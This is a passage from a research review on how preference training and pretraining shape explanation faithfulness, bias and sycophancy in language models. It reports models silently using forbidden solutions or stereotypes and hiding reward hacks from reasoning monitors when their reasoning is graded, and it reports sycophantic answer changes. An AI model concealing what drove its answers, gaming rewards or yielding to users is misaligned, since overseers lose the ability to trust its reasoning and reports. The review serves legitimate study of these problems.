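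The test also covers only the cues that a researcher thinks to try, and a model can be swayed by one that few people would guess. Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a description of a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model put 99.8% of its probability on "neutral", meaning that the text didn't settle the matter. When they added that the building was "greyish", the model put 93.8% on "yes". Its explanation cited the sweeping and didn't mention "greyish".

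Removing one cue cannot reveal its influence when another cue is enough to produce the same answer. If a model would reject an applicant for their name alone or their address alone, changing only the name leaves the verdict unchanged, so the name wrongly appears to have no influence.

### Why a reward can favour silence

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether preference training encourages models to leave a cue they were told to ignore out of their explanations. In their Math Book task, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt contains a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two, one of which is the problem the model has to solve. The instructions forbid the model to use the solutions. The counterfactual prompt replaces the useful solution with one to an unrelated problem.

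In the BiasQA task, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, as in "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service". It is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. The counterfactual prompt replaces the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

The researchers first checked how a reward model scored different responses to 200 algebra problems. It gave correct answers high scores when the response didn't mention the forbidden solutions and lower scores when it did. Without the instruction forbidding their use, correct answers scored highly either way. The reward model was penalising admitted breaches of the rules, which is reasonable, but it could not detect breaches that the text didn't reveal.

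In an invented example, a response earns one point if it is correct and doesn't admit to copying, and zero otherwise. Under the formula for the tuned model with $\beta = 0.5$, that point multiplies the response's relative probability by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4.

| Response | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the correct answer | 40% | 1 | 63.7% |
| Works out a wrong answer | 40% | 0 | 8.6% |
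| Copies the solution without mentioning it | 17% | 1 | 27.1% |
| Copies the solution and mentions it | 3% | 0 | 0.6% |

Honest correct work and unmentioned copying become more likely by the same factor, because the reward model cannot distinguish them. Copying rises overall from 20% to about 28%, because copied answers are always right. But the share of copied answers that mention the copying falls from 15% to about 2%, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

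### Selecting and training for reward

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two off-the-shelf reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues first used best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the reward model's preferences. The table shows the results with the larger reward model. The "target" answer is the correct one in Math Book and the stereotyped one in BiasQA.

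| | Math Book, one response | Math Book, best of 16 | BiasQA, one response | BiasQA, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer with the cue | 75.2% | 93.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Target answer without the cue | 56.4% | 78.6% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Effect of the cue (points) | 18.8 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 20.9 |
| Acknowledgement with the cue | 2.7% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Acknowledgement without the cue | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 8.1% |

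In Math Book, correct answers with the solution present rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy rose even more when the solution was missing, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so much of the gain came from picking better work rather than from more secret copying. The measured effect of including the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0.

The effect may be smaller partly because there was less room for improvement. Without the solution, a single response was wrong 43.6% of the time, and supplying the solution removed 43% of those errors. The best of 16 responses was wrong only 21.4% of the time without the solution, and supplying it removed 70% of those errors. Measured by the share of errors removed, reliance on the solution grew.

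The fall in acknowledgement is also tiny, amounting to about seven responses in one condition and four in the other, out of 254 test problems. The evidence that both rates are low is firmer. Even if every acknowledgement came from a response that needed the solution, only about one in seven such responses would have mentioned it before selection, and about one in nine afterwards.

In BiasQA, selection with the reward model clearly made stereotyping worse, nearly tripling the effect of the occupation. Stereotyped answers rose by 15.7 points, from 56.7% to 72.4%, while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Comparison with the counterfactual prompts makes it less clear that the explanations left out the occupation's influence. Naming an occupation raised acknowledgement by 13.5 points before selection and by 22.2 points afterwards, so acknowledgement roughly kept pace with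 the bias.

The marking in this task was also unreliable. When the researchers checked 100 responses by hand, the marking model agreed with them 95% of the time in Math Book but only 79% of the time in BiasQA, where it tended to find acknowledgements that weren't there. It reported occupational stereotyping in 9.8% of single responses to prompts that named no occupation.

To avoid relying on such averages, Ferreira and colleagues also compared each response with the model's response to a counterfactual version of the same prompt. They called a response unfaithful if it gave the target answer without mentioning the cue and the model didn't give that answer when the cue was removed. The share of unfaithful responses rose steadily with the number of candidates, in both tasks and with both reward models. This rise supports their conclusion better than the falling acknowledgement rate in Math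 Book does.

They then trained the model with DPO. The model wrote ten responses to each training prompt. The response the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer. The next table gives the share of responses that were unfaithful by the same definition. The "majority" rows use the answer that most of 16 samples gave.

| Task and method of answering | Before DPO | DPO with the 8B reward model | DPO with the 27B reward model |
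|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, single most likely response | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Math Book, majority | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| BiasQA, single most likely response | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| BiasQA, majority | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

The outcome depends on the reward model. The larger one increased unfaithful responses in every row, while the smaller one slightly reduced them in BiasQA. A version of the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B gave the same mixed result for the majority answers.

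Chance may also inflate the BiasQA figures. Before DPO, naming the occupation raised the share of stereotyped answers by a net 4.8 points in the most likely responses. But 13.7% of responses switched toward the stereotype without mentioning it, so at least 8.9% must have switched the other way. Many of these switches were probably just reactions to a changed sentence. After DPO with the larger reward model, the net effect rose to 17.6 points, so reliance on stereotypes increased more than the table suggests.

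DPO did not always reduce acknowledgement. In Math Book, the acknowledgement rate for the most likely responses rose from 1.6% to about 4% with either reward model, while the effect of the solution grew from 18 points to 23 or 24. The trained models still used the solutions without mentioning them most of the time.

All these experiments started from a model that Meta had already tuned, although Ferreira and colleagues call it the "base" model. They show that further optimization against a reward model can make stated reasons less faithful, and that the tuned model's explanations already omitted cues it had used. How often the true base model's explanations would have done so remains unknown from these experiments. Ferreira and colleagues propose flagging to the reward model when removing the cue changes the answer, which addresses the cause directly.

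### Training on correct answers

Other kinds of reward may have a different effect. Chua and Evans compared three early reasoning models with ordinary chat models on questions from MMLU, a large collection of exams. The table gives the share of switched answers in which the model described the cue's influence. The judge did not count a bare repetition of the cue.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
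|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the professor 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model, did so only 7% of the time. Pretraining therefore cannot explain the gap. R1's developers mainly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Chua and Evans suggest that writing down relevant factors helps a model reach correct answers, whereas a reward model that scores the whole response may penalize an honest admission.

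They tested the second idea by having GPT-4o score pairs of responses that reached the same answer, only one of which mentioned the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that omitted the cue in 63% to 71% of pairs, and it still favored omission for cues that the prompt didn't forbid. The response that omitted the cue was also usually shorter, so a penalty on length could have the same effect. But GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that developers actually used, which may have scored the responses differently.

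Reasoning models also wrote two to five times as much, which gave them more chances to mention a cue. Chua and Evans checked for this by counting mentions when the cue had no effect, and the reasoning models kept their lead. However, they did no better than random mentions would for two kinds of cue: an answer inserted as the model's own, and a user asking "Are you sure?" Almost no model cited that question as the reason it changed its answer.

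Supervised examples can also teach a model to mention cues, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this improvement. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning written by R1. The fine-tuned model mentioned the professor 48% of the time, compared with almost never for the original chat model. The smaller gain with black squares (9%, against 25% for R1) suggests that the habit transfers unevenly across cues. Asking chat models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

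### Grading the reasoning itself

If the advantage of reasoning models comes from leaving their reasoning ungraded, grading it should remove that advantage. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence for this from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small experimental training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

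Signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant. Comparing these runs is more informative than comparing two finished products, because the runs were otherwise similar.

The effect appears to depend on how much pressure training puts on the reasoning. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning less informative, and aims to avoid applying it.

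Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights help produce both the reasoning and the final answer. Training the answer to score well with a reward model could therefore change the reasoning too.

### Base and tuned models on the same test

Siegel and colleagues provide the broadest direct comparison, covering 34 base models and 41 tuned ones from 13 families. Every prompt included ten worked examples. The prompts for base models also included human-written explanations, which these models needed to produce coherent ones of their own.

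Neither tuned nor base models were consistently more faithful. Tuned models scored higher on common-sense questions with five options, and base models scored higher when judging whether one sentence followed from another. Much of this difference came from the length of the explanations. Base models imitated the human explanations in their examples, which were longer than the tuned models' explanations in the first task and shorter in the second. In both tasks, the models with shorter explanations scored higher, as expected from a correlation measure that tends to give shorter explanations higher scores.

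When the researchers looked at $t$ and $f$ separately, base and tuned models of the same size mostly made the same trade-off between mentioning influential words and mentioning irrelevant ones. Tuning let users ask for more or less detail but didn't clearly improve a model's ability to pick out the words that mattered. Larger models did better on every measure.

This is good evidence against the idea that tuning makes all explanations less faithful. But nobody would disapprove of a model for being influenced by the word "greyish", so raters had no reason to penalize mentioning it. Siegel and colleagues make a similar point about their own result. On common-sense tasks, the most plausible explanation is often the true one, so a model may give true reasons simply because it learned to write plausible ones. With moral and social biases, however, the true reason may be one that raters dislike.

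*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) comes closer to that case by planting a wrong answer key in the prompt and testing four checkpoints of one model. The model concealed the cue more often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did not significantly change this. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still tended to describe the conflict between the planted answer and its own calculation.

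The pretrained checkpoint was hard to interpret. Only about 55% of its responses contained a usable answer until a specially designed prompt raised the figure to over 99%. Even then, when it appeared to conceal a cue's influence, it usually didn't invent another reason. A base model that doesn't mention a cue may just have written a poor explanation, so a comparison should count missing and incoherent justifications separately from misleading ones.

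*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure, of models silently overriding the task they were given. In Tülu 3 8B, the gap was 6.3 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 26.1 after DPO. In a controlled training run without safety data, supervised fine-tuning contributed 8.7 points, and preference training with DPO was the largest contributor, adding another 11.5.

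Both studies found that rewarding correct answers after DPO did not reliably undo the damage. This weakens the most optimistic reading of Chua and Evans's results, that such rewards alone make models faithful. The order of training, the amount of training, and the reasoning examples a model imitates may also matter.

### Using explanations to predict answers

A cue test detects particular omissions but says little about how useful an explanation is overall. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a similar question. Five other language models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

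$$G = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so $G$ is 0.33.

Across 18 tuned models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Tuned models' reasons therefore contain information about how they decide. This is compatible with the concealment results above, because an explanation can be informative in general and still omit a cue that raters would dislike.

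Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

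The first answer alone looks like omission bias, and the model's explanation supports that reading. Together, the two answers suggest a preference for saving women instead. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but the example shows why a stated moral principle needs testing like any other reason.

However, hidden social bias does not seem to account for most of the misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. The prompts did not forbid using any of these facts, so the result does not conflict with the evidence on forbidden cues.

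### The part played by pretraining

Factors other than alignment training also affect whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

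Base models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can hide its reasons may not do so. They still expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

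A newer chatbot may therefore mention fewer cues than its predecessor partly because it has a better base model, even if its developer used the same alignment training. To isolate the effect of alignment training, researchers need to run the cue test on checkpoints with the same pretraining.

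## Finding out whether a bias came from pretraining or from tuning

A bias that a model shows only after tuning may still have come from pretraining. The base model may have had the bias without showing it, as base Mistral apparently did with the certainty effect.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes a model's *latent* bias, which it acquires in pretraining, from its *observed* bias, which appears in its answers. Tuning could raise observed bias by teaching the model a new bias, or by helping it understand the question, which lets a latent bias show. Nobody can measure latent bias directly, so comparing a model before and after tuning can't separate these explanations. Changing the tuning data can help. If the data create a bias, different base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. If the bias comes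 from pretraining, it should stay with the base model whatever the tuning data.

### Swapping the tuning data

The researchers call this swap cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the released tuned versions had moved in opposite directions on two tests.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
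| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

A negative score means the model leaned the opposite way from people. The table alone can't show whether the base model or the tuning data caused the difference, because the two tuned models differ in both. OLMo's tuning data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, while T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

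Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time, which gave 12 models. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights.

The sign of the belief bias on valid arguments followed the base model. All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, whichever data they were tuned on. The size of the bias was less stable. T5 retrained on Flan averaged only 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the released version, so this lighter training may understate how much full tuning can change a bias.

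The certainty effect was much less clear. OLMo retrained on its own Tulu-2 data scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, which average about zero. The reversal from 0.00 to −0.13 in the table may therefore be due to chance in one training run.

### Comparing whole patterns of bias

To compare models on all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers, or vector, and measured the distances between vectors. Thirty of the biases came from the tests by Malberg and colleagues. The researchers then grouped the models by base model or by tuning data and calculated a silhouette score, which for each model is

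$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models can range from −1 to 1, and a higher value means tighter, better separated groups.

Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. These figures include the two released models as well as the 12 new ones. On average, models with the same base were about 11% closer than models with different bases, while sharing tuning data made models only about 4% closer. When the researchers scored each test scenario separately instead of giving each bias one score, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data. Both were better than chance, so the tuning data also had a detectable effect.

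The significance test somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats models that differ only in their seed as independent. There are only four combinations of base model and data, and they can be divided into two pairs in just three ways, so the division by base model would come out best by chance one time in three.

The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The scenario-level silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by tuning data. These models had undergone full fine-tuning, so LoRA can't explain the result. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which is too few for any result to be significant at the 5% level. "Pretraining" is also a broad label here, since T5 and OLMo differ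 in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text.

### How much depends on the seed

Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, shows how much a seed can matter. Three OLMo models trained on identical data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The researchers treat scores within 0.088 of zero as noise, based on the 1,000 test cases for each bias:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.088$$

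This threshold allows for random variation in the choice of test cases but not in training. The third seed differs from the first by about nine times the threshold.

The paper gives every model's scores, so we can roughly estimate how much of the variation among the 12 new models comes from each source. The figures below use squared differences summed over all 32 biases.

| Source of variation | Share |
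|---|---|
| Base model | 20% |
| Tuning data | 13% |
| Particular combination of the two | 11% |
| Seed | 56% |

Random variation between seeds alone would put about 7% in each of the first three rows. Subtracting that leaves 13% for the base model and 6% for the data, so the base model matters about twice as much, which supports the paper's ranking. But the paper describes the effect of seeds as small, and in these figures it is larger than all the other effects combined.

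Averaging over seeds helps only partly. The three-seed averages correlated with the released models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. One surprising bias score in a released model may therefore be weak evidence about the recipe that produced it.

### Similar patterns, different levels

The cross-tuning result seems to contradict the evidence that tuning induces bias. In the earlier study by Itzhak and colleagues, tuning usually raised bias scores, and Cheung and colleagues found strong omission and yes–no biases only in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1. The conflict mostly disappears once a model's score for a given bias is written as a sum:

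$$\text{score} = \mu + \text{base} + \text{data} + \text{combination} + \text{seed}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of all the tuned models, and the other terms are deviations from it. Clustering depends on the differences between models, so $\mu$ cancels out. Every model in the clusters had already been tuned, so any bias that tuning adds to all of them is part of $\mu$, and the clustering test can't detect it.

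Suppose base model A scores 0.1 and −0.1 on two biases, and base model B scores −0.1 and 0.1. Tuning on either dataset adds 0.4 to every score, so A's scores become 0.5 and 0.3, and B's become 0.3 and 0.5. The tuned models' scores will group perfectly by base model, although tuning produced most of their bias.

Belief bias on invalid arguments may be a real example, since it rose from about zero to 0.53 in OLMo and 0.39 in T5. The researchers left it out of the swap because they wanted biases that had moved in opposite directions.

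The experiment is good evidence that base models influence which biases are relatively strong after tuning. It is much weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that developers should address biases in pretraining rather than afterwards. Developers usually want to reduce a bias, and tuning may change its size a lot even when the same biases remain relatively strong. The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 11 billion parameters, so it can't show what preference training does.

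### Reward models also have a base

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied similar logic to preference training. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in the vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

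The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised without closing. Offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and a gap between Qwen and the other two still remained. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, but the pretrained versions showed the same difference in their word probabilities.

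A base model can therefore influence preference training in two ways. It shapes the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula for the tuned model, and it can also shape the reward $r$ if the developer builds the reward model from the same base model.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports a case where preference data mattered more. The test paired the same response with prefixes naming different groups and measured which prefix a model preferred. Before preference training, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic" and Falcon-7B did the opposite. Afterwards, the reward models had similar preferences. Both studies found that training different models on the same preference data makes them more alike, but they disagree about how much.

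### Following a bias through training

Testing intermediate checkpoints can show when a bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model shows bias on this test if it tends to give the stereotyped version a higher probability.

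In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model learned which words occur together. The overall bias score then stayed fairly flat through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, though individual biases changed somewhat. Between the base and tuned versions, the preference for profession stereotypes rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Gender bias still remained stronger than profession bias, which remained stronger than race bias.

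Yahia and colleagues also disrupted the models' processing of the group word and tried to restore the bias with saved activations. Activations from the base model restored it in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own did, and the tuned model's activations worked similarly well in the base model. This is direct evidence that tuning left the stereotyped associations in place, at least in the small models they examined. But measuring the probability of a sentence about Italians is quite different from measuring what an assistant says when asked for advice.

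The overall level can change more in open-ended writing. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If 20% of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 44%. Yet carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so the occupational stereotypes persisted despite a large change in the overall level.

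The jump at fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the prompt changed too, from a first-person description for the base model to continue to an instruction for the tuned models to follow. The fine-tuning data doesn't easily explain the jump either, since it contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of its mentions of these occupations were associated with men.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found almost the opposite combination. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who offers no new evidence. They wrote a verdict on a moral story, such as "wrong", into the assistant's earlier answer. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and Huang and Cai compared how often the model changed the verdict in each case.

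Models usually yielded about as much on average before alignment training as after it, with training moving the average up or down by a median of 0.11. Which stories made a model yield depended much more on tuning. Using Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint to predict which stories made the model yield removed 85% of the remaining error, while using another tuned model from the same base removed only 19%.

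This doesn't contradict the cross-tuning result, because that study looked for a pattern across 32 biases, while Huang and Cai looked for one across 240 stories within a single bias. Huang and Cai also first removed whatever they could predict from the answers a model gave without pressure, which may have included some of what the model inherited from its base.

Their results also show why a bias in the base model no longer means that the model learned it from ordinary text. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra probability of yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers mixed instruction data into late pretraining. A bias in such a base model may come from the same kind of data used for tuning.

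In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute susceptibility to misleading hints largely to alignment tuning. They found that base models were generally much less susceptible than tuned ones. They tested whether a cue changed an originally correct answer, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves. Whether sycophancy appears to come from pretraining may therefore depend on the models and test used.

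### Fine-tuning or preference training?

*Value Drifts* offers a partial explanation of why preference training sometimes changes little. The researchers asked models questions such as whether a country should stop immigration, and classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They recorded how far the average probability of each stance moved and what share of the training steps passed before it neared its highest or lowest point.

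The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the data. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts were in line with the stances in the data, where 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

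The paper suggests that WildChat is neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, fine-tuning passed on a habit that GPT-3.5 may have learned from its own preference training. Finding that a bias appeared during fine-tuning therefore doesn't always show where it began.

Standard preference data then had less effect because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style rather than stance, as the reweighting formula predicts. But the paper understates the change by calling it "minimal". On climate change, reinforcement learning raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 0.27. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on answers about immigration.

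When the researchers created pairs of answers that took opposite stances, DPO had a much larger effect. Training the model to prefer the supportive answers raised its support on immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning on the same data barely changed its support, probably because that method penalizes departures from the reference model.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a preference that first appeared at DPO. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the text stops just before the result. An impartial model should give heads and tails equal probability. OLMo 3.1 32B stayed close to impartial through supervised fine-tuning but favoured the harmless outcome after DPO. The preference never appeared in a parallel version trained for reasoning, whose DPO pairs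 were based on the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. Both studies suggest that the content of the preference pairs matters more than the name of the training stage.

The evidence from larger models points mainly to fine-tuning. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the finished products on tests of refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on tasks. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and did not test moral or framing biases.

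### Tracing a bias without retraining a model

Someone who has only a base model and one tuned version can start by giving the base model a few neutral examples of the task. If the bias appears, tuning probably didn't create it, although it may have strengthened it. If the bias doesn't appear, it may still be latent, or the examples may not have been enough.

The next step is to test another developer's tuned model made from the same base. For example, Meta's chat model and Hermes 3 both started from Llama 3.1 8B. In one of Huang and Cai's stories, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user gave an opposing opinion, the probability of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. A difference this large can't come from the shared base model alone. It could come from the tuning data, the training method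 or the seed, and telling these causes apart requires training several new versions.

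## How rewards based on preferences strengthen a bias

Preference training can strengthen a bias, whether the bias began in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Answers that show the bias need only earn slightly more reward on average than answers that don't.

### From a reward gap to a more common trait

Under the formula for the tuned model, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the share of answers with the trait before preference training and $p'$ the share afterwards. With every average taken over the answers of the model before this training,

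$$p' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

Subtracting $p = \mathbb{E}[g]$ gives

$$p' - p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,e^{r/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when answers with the trait tend to get larger multipliers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result and derive a simpler version for light training. When $1/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

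$$p' - p \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p)\,d}{\beta}$$

where $d$ is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of the rest. At first, then, the trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always or almost never shows the trait.

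Suppose 40% of the model's answers have the trait and score 1.0, while the rest score 0.6. The covariance between the trait and the score is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.096. With $1/\beta = 1$, the approximation gives a rise of 9.6 percentage points in the trait's share, and the exact rise is 9.9. With $1/\beta = 5$, training multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{5\times0.4}$, or about 7.4, and the share rises from 40% to 83%.

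Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.4 means that raters choose the answer with the trait 60% of the time. A 60–40 preference among raters has therefore become an 83–17 split in the model's behaviour.

### What the KL penalty prevents

The penalty on drifting from the reference model, whose strength is $\beta$, slows this process. The table varies $\beta$ in the same example.

| $\beta$ | $1/\beta$ | Share with the trait | KL divergence (nats) |
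|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 99.9% | 0.91 |

A strong penalty keeps the change small, but no value of $\beta$ stops the trait from becoming more common as long as it raises the reward. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so a shift toward flattery is penalized as much as an equal shift toward accuracy. Even a model that always showed the trait would have a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats.

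The penalty protects much better against traits that were initially rare. If one answer in a thousand had the trait, the same reward gap with $\beta = 0.2$ would raise its share to only 0.7%. Most of the biases in this report are not rare, because any base model often writes "no" or "his".

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Doubling the rewards in the example would raise the share from 83% to 97% at the same $\beta$. The reward model would still rank every pair of answers the same way, so a test that checks only rankings would miss the difference.

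Best-of-N selection, by contrast, uses the ranking of the answers and ignores the size of the reward gap. In the example, the best of four answers would have the trait 87% of the time, whether the gap was 0.4 or 0.004.

A weaker penalty can even reverse the direction in which training changes a trait's share of answers. Suppose answers without the trait all score 0.6, while 95% of answers with the trait score 0.5 and 5% score 1.5, for an average of 0.55. With $\beta = 1$, the trait's share falls from 40% to 39.6%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 77%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few answers that score 1.5. A small trial with a strong penalty could therefore make it seem that training reduces a bias that it would increase with a weaker penalty.

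### Length and formatting

Rewards for length and formatting are better documented than most. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. GPT-4 had stronger preferences as a judge. When two answers differed only in bold type, it chose the bold version 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half.

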